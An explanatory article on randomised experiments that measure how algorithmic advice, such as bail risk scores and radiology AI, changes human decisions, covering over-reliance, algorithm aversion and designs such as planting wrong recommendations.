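# Randomised A/B tests of algorithmic advice shown to human decision-makers

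## What these experiments test

A randomised A/B test of algorithmic advice is an experiment that randomly varies what a person sees of an algorithm's output before making a decision. People now make many decisions with such output available. For example, a judge reads a risk score before a bail hearing, a radiologist looks at a scan on which a program has marked a possible tumour, and a benefits officer opens a claim that software has flagged for refusal. The experimenter prepares two or more versions of the display, called arms, and compares the decisions that follow each one.

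The decision-maker is the person who makes the final decision, and a case is each matter to be decided (a defendant, a patient, a claim). The algorithm's output can be a recommendation, which is a proposed decision, or a score, which is a number such as the predicted risk that a defendant will miss a court date.

Developers usually evaluate an algorithm on its own, by comparing its predictions with what later happened. This measures how often the algorithm is right, but a decision-maker may ignore good advice or abandon a correct view to follow bad advice. Raji and Liu (2025) argue in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* that accuracy figures therefore give little assurance that decisions will improve. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point to many studies in which people with AI advice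 did worse than the AI alone.

AI advice can reduce errors overall and still cause many new ones. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (Lehner and Yeo, 2025) gives illustrative figures for clinicians who read cancer scans. The clinicians err in 23.5% of cases without AI and 20% with it. Using AI prevents an error in 11.5% of all cases but causes one in 8%. A hospital may not weigh the two equally, since missing a cancer that the clinician would have found unaided can lead to a malpractice suit.

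### Notation

Most of the notation below comes from *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues.

| Symbol | Meaning | For a benefit claim |
|---|---|---|
| Z | Whether the decision-maker sees the output | 1 = shown, 0 = hidden |
| A | The algorithm's recommendation, which exists even when nobody sees it | 1 = refuse, 0 = grant |
| D | The decision | 1 = refuse, 0 = grant |
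| Y | The outcome that shows which decision was right | 1 = claimant ineligible, 0 = eligible |
| D(1) | What the decision-maker would decide in this case with the output shown | 1 or 0 |
| D(0) | What the decision-maker would decide in this case with the output hidden | 1 or 0 |

For a benefit claim, the decision D and the recommendation A are each right when they match the correct answer Y. Judging decisions is harder in other settings because the decision can prevent anyone from observing the correct answer. For example, a defendant in jail cannot miss a court date, so no one can observe whether they would have missed it if released.

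D(1) and D(0) are potential outcomes. Both are defined for every case, but the experiment reveals only one of them, because the same person cannot decide the same case twice with a fresh mind. The effect of the output on a single decision, D(1) − D(0), therefore stays unknown. Its average does not. Random assignment makes the cases with the output shown and those with it hidden alike on average, so that

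E[D(1) − D(0)] = E[D | Z = 1] − E[D | Z = 0],

where E stands for the average over cases. The equation holds only if showing the output in one case leaves the decisions in other cases unchanged; a breach of this condition is called interference. Claims about Y need a further condition, which is that the output affects the outcome only through the decision. Ben-Michael and colleagues rely on single-blinding for this: the defendant does not know whether the judge saw a recommendation.

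### An invented benefits office

In a hypothetical benefits office, 40 caseworkers decide 200 claims each, 8,000 in all. The algorithm is right on 90% of claims. Without advice, caseworkers err on 20% of the claims the algorithm gets right and 20% of those it gets wrong. Suppose for now that a later audit establishes the correct decision on every claim.

| | Caseworker right without advice | Caseworker wrong without advice | Total |
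|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm right | 5,760 | 1,440 | 7,200 |
| Algorithm wrong | 640 | 160 | 800 |
| Total | 6,400 | 1,600 | 8,000 |

*Due Process on Hold* (2026), a study of access to food assistance in the United States, cites a randomised trial in a similar setting. In that trial, a chatbot helped caseworkers with factual questions when its answers were accurate.

If no caseworker rejects a recommendation they would have reached unaided, advice can matter only in the 2,080 claims where the algorithm's recommendation differs from the caseworker's own decision. The algorithm is right in 1,440 of those claims and wrong in 640. Caseworkers who followed it only in the 1,440 would err in 2% of all claims, while those who followed it only in the 640 would err in 28%, even though the algorithm is right in 90% of all claims in both cases.

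### Why agreement is not evidence of reliance

An agency that already uses an algorithm can easily count how often its staff decide as the algorithm recommends. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives the usual formula for this "agreement fraction" as the number of decisions that match the algorithm's divided by the total number of decisions. A high fraction does not by itself show that staff rely on the tool, because they might have made the same decisions without it. In the invented office, agreement is 74% before anyone has seen a recommendation, because caseworker and algorithm are both right in 5,760 claims and both wrong in 160. If both found the same claims difficult, so that caseworkers also erred on all 800 claims the algorithm got wrong, agreement without advice would be 90%.

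Real decision-makers also often make the choice an algorithm recommends without seeing its recommendation. Ben-Michael and colleagues report that in a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge's bail decisions matched the algorithm's recommendation in about 70% of cases when the judge did not see it and about 75% when the judge did. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to choose treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The clinicians chose the AI's treatment about 42% of the time when they saw its recommendation and 33% when they did not. The study had only 24 decisions in each condition, so the nine-point gap could easily be due to chance.

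Decisions without the output supply the baseline that a simple count of agreement lacks. Raji and Liu model a decision-maker who has a default decision for each case and who, when the recommendation differs from it, follows the recommendation with a certain probability. Agreement always overstates that probability unless everyone follows or the two never coincide by themselves. If the probability is the same across cases, and if advice never drives people away from a view they already held, a little algebra recovers it:

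probability of following when the two differ = (agreement when shown − agreement when hidden) / (1 − agreement when hidden).

For the clinicians this is 9/67, or about 13%, far below 42%. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies a similar calculation case by case, separately for correct and incorrect advice, to data in which one group had advice and another had none.

The separation matters because the overall agreement rate does not show whether decisions improved. Suppose that agreement in the benefits office rises from 74% to 87% once caseworkers see the recommendations. They have then changed their decision in 1,040 claims, half of those where they and the algorithm originally differed. The same 87% agreement can produce different error rates, depending on which recommendations they followed. If the algorithm is right in all 1,040 claims, the error rate falls from 20% to 7%. If caseworkers follow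 half of the right recommendations and half of the wrong ones, it falls to 15%. If they follow all 640 wrong recommendations and only 400 right ones, it rises to 23%.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar result from experiments on AI systems that combine several kinds of input. Participants who saw the system's conclusion from each input followed its advice more often, but they became no better at telling right advice from wrong.

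### Over-reliance, under-reliance, aversion and appreciation

Over-reliance, also called automation bias, means following a wrong recommendation when one would have decided correctly without it (A ≠ Y, D(0) = Y and D(1) = A). The caseworkers can over-rely in 640 claims, and the natural measure is the share of those claims in which they do so.

Under-reliance means rejecting a correct recommendation and deciding wrongly instead (A = Y and D(1) ≠ Y). In the office, this can happen in the 1,440 claims that caseworkers would get wrong on their own. The same person can over-rely and under-rely in the same week. Caseworkers who follow half of all recommendations that differ from their own view over-rely in 320 claims and under-rely in 720, so reliance can't be placed on a single scale from too little to too much.

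Not all published studies use the words this way. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that in ten of them, any acceptance of wrong advice counted as over-reliance, whatever the person would have decided alone. By that rule, the caseworkers over-rely in the 160 claims where they would have made the same mistake without the algorithm's advice.

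Another ten of the 22 used the approach from *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023). Participants decide, see the advice, then decide again. The analysis excludes all cases where the first decision already matched the advice. Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) explain in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* that these cases cannot show whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgement.

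In this design, the first decision stands in for D(0), and the experimenter can see individual people change their minds, which comparing separate arms does not allow. But the design also changes how people work, and someone who has just committed to an answer may treat advice differently from someone who sees the recommendation on opening the file. The first decision may also be less independent than it looks, since von Felten and colleagues observed that repeated exposure to the AI could influence what participants answered before they saw the next piece of advice.

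Guo and colleagues raise a deeper objection to judging reliance case by case. Suppose the caseworkers cannot tell good recommendations from bad. Where they and the algorithm differ, the algorithm is right in 1,440 of 2,080 claims, or 69%, so their best policy is to follow it every time. They then err in 10% of claims, the lowest rate they can achieve, but the case-by-case definition counts them as over-relying in all 640 claims where over-reliance is possible. Guo and colleagues would instead compare how often people follow differing advice with how often an ideally rational person with the same information would follow it. By that definition, these caseworkers do not over-rely. The case-by-case definition is still more useful to an office that wants to know how many people lose a correct decision because of the algorithm, but a count of such losses does not by itself prove that the staff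 were careless.

Algorithm aversion means giving advice less weight because it comes from an algorithm, and algorithm appreciation means giving it more weight for that reason. A caseworker who rejects an algorithm's recommendation because the claimant's payslips contradict it might well have rejected the same advice from a colleague, but writers often call any refusal to follow an algorithm "aversion". To measure aversion, an experimenter has to keep the advice the same, vary its stated source and compare how far decisions move towards the advice.

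Neither aversion nor appreciation refers to Y, so neither implies a mistake. Aversion to a poor algorithm improves decisions. Over-reliance doesn't imply appreciation either, because people who accept half of all wrong recommendations from software may accept just as many from a supervisor. People's opinions of the source can also differ from how much they rely on it. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites research in which radiologists rated identical advice less favourably when it carried an AI label, although the label changed neither their accuracy nor their reliance on the advice. A questionnaire would have shown an aversion that was absent from their decisions.

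### Four things to randomise

These quantities differ, so they need different experiments. An experimenter can randomise whether the output appears, whether it is correct, what source it is attributed to, or what number it displays.

| What varies at random | Arms | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Output shown or hidden | Does seeing the output change decisions, and does it improve them? |
| Correctness | Right recommendation or planted wrong one | How often does a wrong recommendation mislead people who would otherwise decide correctly? |
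| Label | Same advice, presented as an algorithm's or a person's | Does the stated source alone change the weight of the advice? |
| Score | Algorithm's own number or an altered one | How much do decisions move with the number on display? |

In the benefits office, a test of presence would show the recommendation on about 4,000 of the 8,000 claims. About 400 of those recommendations would be wrong, and about 320 of these would be on claims that caseworkers would have decided correctly alone. With so few such claims, the test could estimate the overall change in errors fairly well but leave the rate of over-reliance rather uncertain, which is a reason to plant wrong recommendations on purpose. A test of labels would not make that rate clearer, because the two arms would look the same if caseworkers deferred to wrong advice from a senior colleague as readily as to wrong advice from the algorithm.

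## Showing the recommendation in some cases and hiding it in others

To test whether seeing a recommendation changes decisions, an office runs the algorithm on every case. Its software stores each recommendation, then randomly chooses whether to show it to the decision-maker. The software also logs whether the decision-maker opened the recommendation and what they decided. The analyst compares all the cases assigned to have the recommendation shown with all those assigned to have it hidden, whether or not anyone opened it.

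Much of the analysis depends on computing recommendations even for the cases where they are hidden. Without them, a benefits office might learn that refusals rose by two points but not whether they rose on the claims the algorithm would have refused. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, describe the tool as "silently deployed" on the hidden cases. They also assume that nobody updates or retrains the algorithm during the trial, since otherwise the early and late cases would test different tools.

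### The Dane County bail trial

The Dane County trial followed this procedure on paper. Soon after an arrest, a judge there decides whether to release the person on a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court, or to require cash bail. The algorithm, the Public Safety Assessment, uses age and criminal history to rate, from 1 to 6, the person's risk of missing a court date and their risk of committing a new crime. It also flags a raised risk of violent crime. A local formula then turns the scores into a recommendation of signature bond or cash bail, which the judge is free to ignore.

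In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe a trial in Dane County in which court clerks worked out the assessment for every case but gave the judge a printout only if the case number ended in an even digit. This rule is predictable, so a prosecutor who could influence the case number could also choose the arm. In Dane County, only the clerk who issued the numbers knew which ones were pending, and the two groups had similar backgrounds. A new pilot can avoid the problem by having software assign the arm at random after the case is registered.

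The published analysis covers 1,891 people at their first hearing, all before one judge. Ben-Michael and colleagues compared the judge's decisions with the recommendations in each arm.

**Assessment hidden (943 cases)**

| | Signature bond recommended | Cash bail recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Judge chose signature bond | 510 (54.1%) | 195 (20.7%) |
| Judge chose cash bail | 89 (9.4%) | 149 (15.8%) |

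**Assessment shown (948 cases)**

| | Signature bond recommended | Cash bail recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Judge chose signature bond | 543 (57.3%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Judge chose cash bail | 70 (7.4%) | 173 (18.2%) |

The judge and the assessment agreed in 659 of the 943 hidden cases (69.9%) and in 716 of the 948 shown cases (75.5%). The difference is 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0 and a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 10 points. The printout therefore probably influenced the judge, though not by much. If it never led the judge to disagree with the assessment when they would otherwise have agreed, it changed about 19% of the decisions in which the two would otherwise have differed (5.6 divided by the 30.1% of hidden cases in which they disagreed).

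The judge required cash bail in 25.2% of the cases where the recommendation was hidden and 25.6% of those where it was shown, and Imai, Jiang and colleagues accordingly report little overall effect on decisions. But the effect depended on what was recommended. Where the recommendation was cash bail, the judge required it in 43% of cases without the printout and 52% with it. Where the recommendation was a signature bond, the judge required cash bail in 15% of cases without the printout and 11% with it. These shifts nearly cancel in the overall rate, and analysts can separate them only because the recommendations were logged in the hidden cases too.

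A later trial of the same assessment in four Utah counties produced a similar gain in agreement but a very different effect on bail. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses 9,855 first arrests from the trial. Utah judges decided from files, without a hearing, and were much harsher than the algorithm. They imposed cash bail when the assessment favoured release in 52.7% of all cases where they were not shown it, and in 46.1% where they were. Agreement works out at about 42% without the assessment and 48% with it, a gain close to Dane County's. Because most disagreements were cases in which the judge was harsher, the overall use of cash bail also fell, from about 82% of cases to 76%.

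The Dane County printout listed the recommendation, the scores, and the age and criminal history behind the scores, so a judge might have changed a decision after reading about an old conviction. The trial therefore estimates the effect of the whole printout. An office that wants to measure the effect of the recommendation alone has to provide the same background information in both arms and hide only the recommendation in one of them.

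With a sample of this size, dividing the cases further soon leaves too few in each group. Only 400 of the 1,891 people were women, and Imai, Jiang and colleagues report only suggestive evidence that the assessment made the judge more lenient towards women. It is a separate question whether the judge became more accurate, because the bail decision affects what anyone can later observe.

### Offering the output and using it

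A caseworker can hardly avoid reading a recommendation to refuse when it appears at the top of a claim, but a chat assistant gives no advice until someone types a question, and many people may never do so. Comparing the assigned arms therefore measures the effect of making the assistant available, which is what a manager needs to know when deciding whether to buy it. The effect of using the assistant can be much larger, and a careless estimate of it can even have the opposite sign.

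Suppose the benefits office makes a chat assistant available on only 4,000 of 8,000 claims, chosen at random. Caseworkers open it on 1,200 of those 4,000.

| | Claims | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant withheld | 4,000 | 800 | 20% |
| Assistant available | 4,000 | 740 | 18.5% |
| Available and opened | 1,200 | 300 | 25% |
| Available but unopened | 2,800 | 440 | 15.7% |

A fair comparison, between the two randomised groups of 4,000, shows that making the assistant available reduced errors by 1.5 points. Caseworkers made more errors on the claims where they opened the assistant than on those where they did not, but people ask for help with hard claims, so this difference is not evidence that the assistant misled them.

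To estimate the effect of use, let Z now stand for assignment (1 = available, 0 = withheld) and let U record whether the caseworker opened the assistant. Then

effect of using = effect of availability / (share with U = 1 when Z = 1 − share with U = 1 when Z = 0).

In the example, this is 1.5 / 0.30, or 5 percentage points. Without the assistant, the error rate on the 1,200 claims where caseworkers opened it would have been about 30% instead of 25%.

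The division relies on assumptions that random assignment does not guarantee:

- Availability changes a decision only if the caseworker opens the assistant. This fails if people check claims less carefully because they know that help is one click away.
- Nobody opens the assistant only when the office has withheld it. A system that really blocks access ensures this.
- There is no interference between claims. A caseworker who learns a rule from the assistant on Monday may apply it to a claim without the assistant on Tuesday.

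Even when all three hold, the 5 points apply only to claims on which someone opened the assistant because it was available. They don't predict what would happen if the office made everyone use it. Caseworkers may also consult a different chat assistant on their own phones. If the office cannot log that use, it cannot calculate the denominator, and the trial compares the office's assistant with whatever people already use.

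Logging hidden output is also harder for a chat assistant, because its answer depends on the question, and nobody asks a question when the assistant's advice is withheld. An office could send the assistant a standard question about every claim and store the replies, but these may differ from the answers a caseworker would have received. Wang and Baiocchi restrict their framework to algorithms that produce a single recommended decision, and note that many generative systems fall outside it.

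#### Two field settings

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran a trial in which decision-makers could choose whether to look at an algorithm's risk score. In an American child protection agency, teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning and decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a random set of the 4,681 families in the trial, a team could consult a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the agency would later place the child in foster care. The teams did so in at least 73% of decisions. When the score was available, children later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the agency investigated about the same number of families in both arms.

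The 21% is the effect of making the tool available, and it is the safer figure for a county considering the tool. Dividing it by 0.73 to estimate the effect of using the tool would give about 29% of the control group's injury rate, but 73% is a minimum for use, so the true ratio could be closer to 21%. The calculation also assumes that the tool made no difference to discussions in which nobody consulted it. That is doubtful in a team meeting, where one person's interest in the score may change which part of a family's history the others look up.

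*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) is an early study of AI Consult, an assistant built on a large language model that works inside the electronic patient record at Penda Health's clinics in Kenya. The study reports that clinicians with access to the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. It also notes that these results required active efforts to get clinicians to use the tool, so an organisation that simply switches on similar software may see a smaller effect.

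A later trial in the same network, reported by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, measured patient outcomes. It randomly assigned clinical officers to use the record system with or without AI assistance, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. According to the medical news service ReachMD, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI arm and 2.0% in the other. The difference was not statistically significant. The reference service epocrates adds that the software read notes as clinicians typed them and flagged concerns, and that clinicians chose what to adopt. It also reports that reviewers who did not know which arm a case came from rated the diagnoses and treatment plans in the AI arm more highly.

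These results have several possible explanations. Better plans may not change outcomes within two weeks for patients who mostly recover anyway. The trial could also have missed a modest benefit, since treatment failed for only about 200 patients. And clinicians may have ignored some of the advice that would have mattered most. More generally, Wang and Baiocchi note that a null result can reflect how a tool delivers its help, because the tool can benefit patients only through what clinicians do. A log of which warnings clinicians opened and acted on helps to distinguish these explanations, though the main comparison should still be by assigned arm.

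### When the average hides harm

In the invented benefits office, the simpler kind of advice, a recommendation displayed on the claim, now gets its test. Suppose that it reduces caseworkers' errors from 20% to 14% where the algorithm is right and raises them from 20% to 30% where it is wrong. Applied to all 8,000 claims, the rates give these totals:

| | Claims | Errors without advice | Errors with advice |
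|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm right | 7,200 | 1,440 (20%) | 1,008 (14%) |
| Algorithm wrong | 800 | 160 (20%) | 240 (30%) |
| All claims | 8,000 | 1,600 (20%) | 1,248 (15.6%) |

The overall error rate falls from 20% to 15.6%, so the office could fairly call the pilot a success. But on the 800 claims where the algorithm is wrong, caseworkers make 50% more errors than they would alone. This increase is hidden in the average because the algorithm is right on 90% of claims. If its accuracy dropped to 60%, perhaps after a change in the benefit rules, and caseworkers responded to its advice in the same way, the error rate would be 20.4%, slightly worse than with no advice at all.

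The office can divide the claims in this way only if it has logged the recommendations it hid and an audit has established the right answers. If half the claims are in each arm and we treat claims as independent, the 4.4-point overall improvement has a 95% interval of about 3 to 6 points. The interval for the 10-point increase in errors on claims with wrong recommendations is much wider, from 4 to 16 points.

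#### Radiologists with and without AI

An average of zero can hide just as much. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from past patients and state the probability that each patient had certain abnormalities. The researchers independently varied whether the radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, calculated from the X-ray alone, and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, including the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

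| | History hidden | History shown |
|---|---|---|
| AI hidden | X-ray only | X-ray and history |
| AI shown | X-ray and AI | X-ray, AI and history |

Crossing the two lets one experiment measure the effect of the AI, the effect of the history, and whether either one changes the value of the other. It also shows whether people have useful information that the algorithm lacks. If the history improves radiologists' readings, a radiologist who has it may be right to depart from the advice of an AI that was not given it.

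Radiologists are expensive to recruit and differ widely in skill, so the researchers had each participant work under several conditions. Most read 60 patients' cases, 15 under each condition, and never saw the same case twice. Another group read every case under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart to let memories fade. A third group read 50 cases without the AI and then read them again with it. Having a radiologist read a case twice shows how their answer changes with the AI, but the answer might also change just because they are reading the case again. The researchers found similar effects on diagnostic quality across the designs.

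The AI on its own was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, their own estimates moved closer to the AI's, shrinking the average gap by 18.3%, but their accuracy did not improve on average. Seeing the clinical history improved their accuracy, reducing the average distance from the correct diagnosis by 4%. Agarwal and colleagues define the correct diagnosis by the pooled opinion of five experienced chest radiologists who had seen the history. They acknowledge that this puts the AI at a disadvantage, because it had not seen the history, although their results were similar under several other definitions.

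The average effect was zero because gains and losses cancelled out. The AI helped when it gave a very low probability of an abnormality and did harm when the probability was intermediate. It also helped radiologists who had been unsure on their own, but those who had been confident that the abnormality was absent did worse with it. A hospital that saw only the average might conclude that radiologists had ignored the AI, when they had actually used it badly.

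To describe what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fit a model of how a radiologist combines the two readings:

log odds after seeing the AI = b × evidence from the AI + d × log odds from the radiologist's own reading.

The AI's evidence is a log likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how many times more probable its output is if the abnormality is present than if it is absent. A radiologist who combined this evidence perfectly with their own reading would give each a weight of 1 (b = d = 1) and count only what the AI added to that reading. The participants gave the AI too little weight relative to their own view (b was smaller than d). They also treated its output as independent evidence, although both readings came from the same X-ray. For instance, they counted a shadow twice if it had already worried them and also raised the AI's probability.

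In the model, someone who only underweights the AI still benefits from seeing it, because their judgement moves in the right direction, though not far enough. Someone who counts the same evidence twice can move too far and make a worse decision. Telling these radiologists to trust the AI more would therefore not correct the double counting.

#### Judging ages from photographs

Showing people an AI's probability clearly improved average accuracy in a much simpler task. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, asked 732 people recruited online to look at 160 photographs and state the probability that each person pictured was over 21. They randomly assigned 493 participants to see AI predictions on half of the photographs, while the other 239 never saw any predictions. People without the AI were right 65.5% of the time on those photographs, and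 access to it raised accuracy by 6.9 percentage points (standard error about 0.6).

Caplin and colleagues also used the photographs that everyone judged alone to measure how accurate each person was without help and how well their confidence matched their accuracy. This way, nobody had to commit to an answer before receiving advice on the same photograph. Less accurate people gained more from the AI. Among equally accurate people, those with a more realistic view of their own ability gained more. Less confident people did relatively worse on photographs where the AI was wrong, and more confident people did relatively worse where it was right. The same division appeared in the benefits office, and it suggests that giving all staff the same warning about trusting the algorithm would help some and hurt others.

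The experiment is stronger evidence about who benefits from good advice than about how much a particular workplace would gain, so the 6.9 points should not be taken as a forecast for an office or a hospital. The AI did better than about 94% of the people working alone, and the researchers told participants that it was more accurate than the average person. They also used pilot studies to choose photographs for which the AI's probabilities were reliable and both people and the AI had something to contribute. Participants had little private knowledge to weigh against the AI's prediction, compared with people reading X-rays.

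### Why disagreement does not reveal aversion

In Dane County the judge went against the recommendation in 232 of the 948 cases with a printout. This could be due to distrust of algorithms or to better information, since the judge always had a police officer's account of the arrest and sometimes heard from the defence about the person's job, family and ties to the area. The judge might also have accepted the assessment's estimate of the risk but considered cash bail too harsh a response. The recommendation was harsher than the judge's decision in 162 of the 232 cases. All three explanations would produce the same entries in the tables, and the hidden arm doesn't help to choose between them, because it shows what the judge decides without the assessment but not why the judge departs from the recommendation.

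Even knowing the correct answers would not reveal whether the caseworkers were biased against algorithms. In the benefits office, 1,008 errors remain on claims where the algorithm's advice was right. All of them count as under-reliance because the decisions were wrong, but the caseworkers may have had nothing against algorithms.

In the child protection trial, Grimon and Mills found that injuries fell when teams had access to the tool, even though the teams did not investigate more of the children with high scores. An analyst looking only for agreement might have mistakenly concluded that social workers were resisting the algorithm. Notes from the team discussions suggest that the score drew attention to facts it did not include, such as a recent change in the family. The researchers also estimate that teams with the tool did better than the algorithm would have done alone, but this estimate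 comes from a statistical simulation, because no arm of the trial let the algorithm decide.

Varying access to both the AI and other information, as in the radiology experiment, can show that people have good grounds for some of their disagreement with the AI. Comparing people with an ideal reader can also show that they give the AI too little weight. Neither result shows that they discount it because it is an algorithm. In the age experiment, 68% of those with the AI did worse than they would have by copying its answers, but this may reflect overconfidence rather than aversion to algorithms. Nearly 80% of participants overestimated their own accuracy when working alone, and such people might have given just as little weight to a skilled human adviser. The experiment could not test this because no arm offered a human adviser.

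## Planting wrong recommendations to measure over-reliance

In the invented benefits office, a test that only shows or hides recommendations displays about 400 wrong ones. If the algorithm were 99% accurate, the test would display about 40, which would make over-reliance even harder to measure.

Natural errors also tend to fall on hard cases, because a missing document or an unusual income can confuse people as well as software. Suppose caseworkers working alone err on 60% of the claims the algorithm gets wrong, instead of the 20% assumed so far. They would then get only 160 of the 400 claims right on their own, and only on those could a wrong recommendation mislead them. An analyst who compared errors under wrong recommendations with errors under right ones would find a wide gap even if no caseworker had read the recommendations. Comparing shown with hidden recommendations avoids that mistake,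 but the result still describes only the hard claims and does not show how good advice would have changed decisions on them.

### The same case with right, wrong or no advice

The experimenter can instead choose which recommendations are wrong. The office takes closed claims whose correct answers it already knows and prepares three versions of each, with a correct recommendation, a wrong one or none. Different caseworkers see different versions of a claim, and each caseworker works on claims from all three arms but never sees the same claim twice. Because every claim appears in all three arms, hard claims are equally common in each.

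Suppose that the 40 caseworkers each decide 60 closed claims, 20 per arm.

| Arm | Decisions | Right decisions | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | 800 | 640 | 80% |
| Right recommendation | 800 | 720 | 90% |
| Wrong recommendation | 800 | 496 | 62% |

Compared with no recommendation, wrong recommendations reduce accuracy by 18 percentage points here, and right ones raise it by 10. Dividing that harm by the share of decisions that were right without advice gives the rate of over-reliance, 18/80 or 22.5%. Dividing the benefit by the share that were wrong without advice gives 10/20, so right recommendations correct half of the errors that caseworkers would otherwise make. Both rates are exact only if wrong advice never leads anyone to the right answer and right advice never drives anyone away from it. Otherwise the true rates are higher, because these opposite changes partly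 cancel out in the totals.

Some experiments lack a no-advice arm and report only the gap between right and wrong recommendations, which is 28 points here. That gap combines the harm from wrong advice with the benefit from right advice. It would also be 28 points if wrong advice subtracted 8 points and right advice added 20, but an office with those results would have much less reason to worry about over-reliance.

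Some studies count any answer that matches a wrong suggestion as automation bias, including *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation in which trainee doctors read breast images. By that rule, the caseworkers' rate of automation bias would be 38% instead of 22.5%.

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, down from 19 of 30 without AI. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. With so few readers in each group, the pattern by experience is only suggestive.

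*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis (Sánchez, 2026), describes the other study, in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. A test in which every planted error is a false alarm would not detect this kind of over-reliance. In the benefits office, some planted errors should therefore recommend paying ineligible claimants and others refusing eligible ones.

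### Mammograms and diagnostic vignettes

Two of the best-known medical experiments with planted errors gave all participants access to advice. In one, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. They had help from what they believed was an AI system, which suggested the correct category for the first ten mammograms and a wrong one for 12 of the next 40.

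| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Wrong suggestions evidently had a large influence, even on very experienced radiologists. But nobody rated the mammograms without a suggestion, so the gaps combine the harm from wrong advice with the benefit of right advice. Each radiologist also received right and wrong suggestions on different mammograms, which may not have been equally difficult. Sánchez points out that 12 errors in 40 is far more than systems in clinical use make, and that the readings had no consequences for patients. He takes the experiment as evidence that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but does not treat the figures as estimates for routine screening.

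Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, randomised people instead of cases. They gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written patient cases, with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the original recommendations, and the other half received versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which arm each answer came from. The average score was 84.9% with the original recommendations and 73.3% with the altered ones. The adjusted difference was 14 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7).

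This average probably understates the errors' effect on the cases that contained them. If the errors had no effect on the three unaltered cases, the difference on the altered ones was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that roughly 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the advice was probably larger. But the errors might also have affected the unaltered cases, for example if a physician who noticed one error then ignored good advice on the next patient.

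The Pakistani trial had no group without advice, so the 14-point drop could consist entirely of lost benefit from correct advice. An earlier trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez describes, gives some reason to doubt this. Access to GPT-4 raised physicians' scores on similar tasks by only 2 points, with a 95% interval from −4 to 8. If correct advice helped as little in the Pakistani trial, most of the drop was harm from the wrong advice. The two trials used different physicians and cases, so this is only weak evidence.

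All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on using AI critically, but wrong advice still affected them. As Sánchez notes, the trial can't show whether the course helped, because it included no untrained physicians.

### Asking for a first answer

The office could also have caseworkers decide each claim before and after they see the recommendation. Suppose it does this for the 1,600 decisions with a recommendation in the invented test, and this doesn't change the final decisions. Caseworkers initially get 80% of the claims right in each arm.

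| | Decisions in which the first answer and the recommendation differ | What caseworkers do | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendation | 160 wrong first answers | Correct 80 | 50% |
| Wrong recommendation | 640 right first answers | Keep 496 | 77.5% |

Schemmer and colleagues call these two shares relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / all wrong first answers that met right advice

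relative self-reliance = right first answers kept against wrong advice / all right first answers that met wrong advice.

The rate of over-reliance is 1 minus relative self-reliance, or 22.5% here.

Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people online to judge whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with AI advice that was right on eight reviews and wrong on the other eight. In the group that saw the advice without explanations, participants corrected 29.6% of their wrong first answers when the advice was right. When it was wrong, they kept 71.9% of their right first answers and changed the other 28.1%. They therefore gave way to right and wrong advice almost equally often, and mostly kept their own view in both cases. Schemmer and colleagues nevertheless interpret the 71.9% as evidence that people could recognise wrong advice.

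A second group also saw which words in the review had influenced the AI. They corrected 38.9% of their wrong first answers and gave way to wrong advice 30.5% of the time. The gap between these two rates was larger than in the first group, though the improvement in corrections was only borderline significant (p = 0.05).

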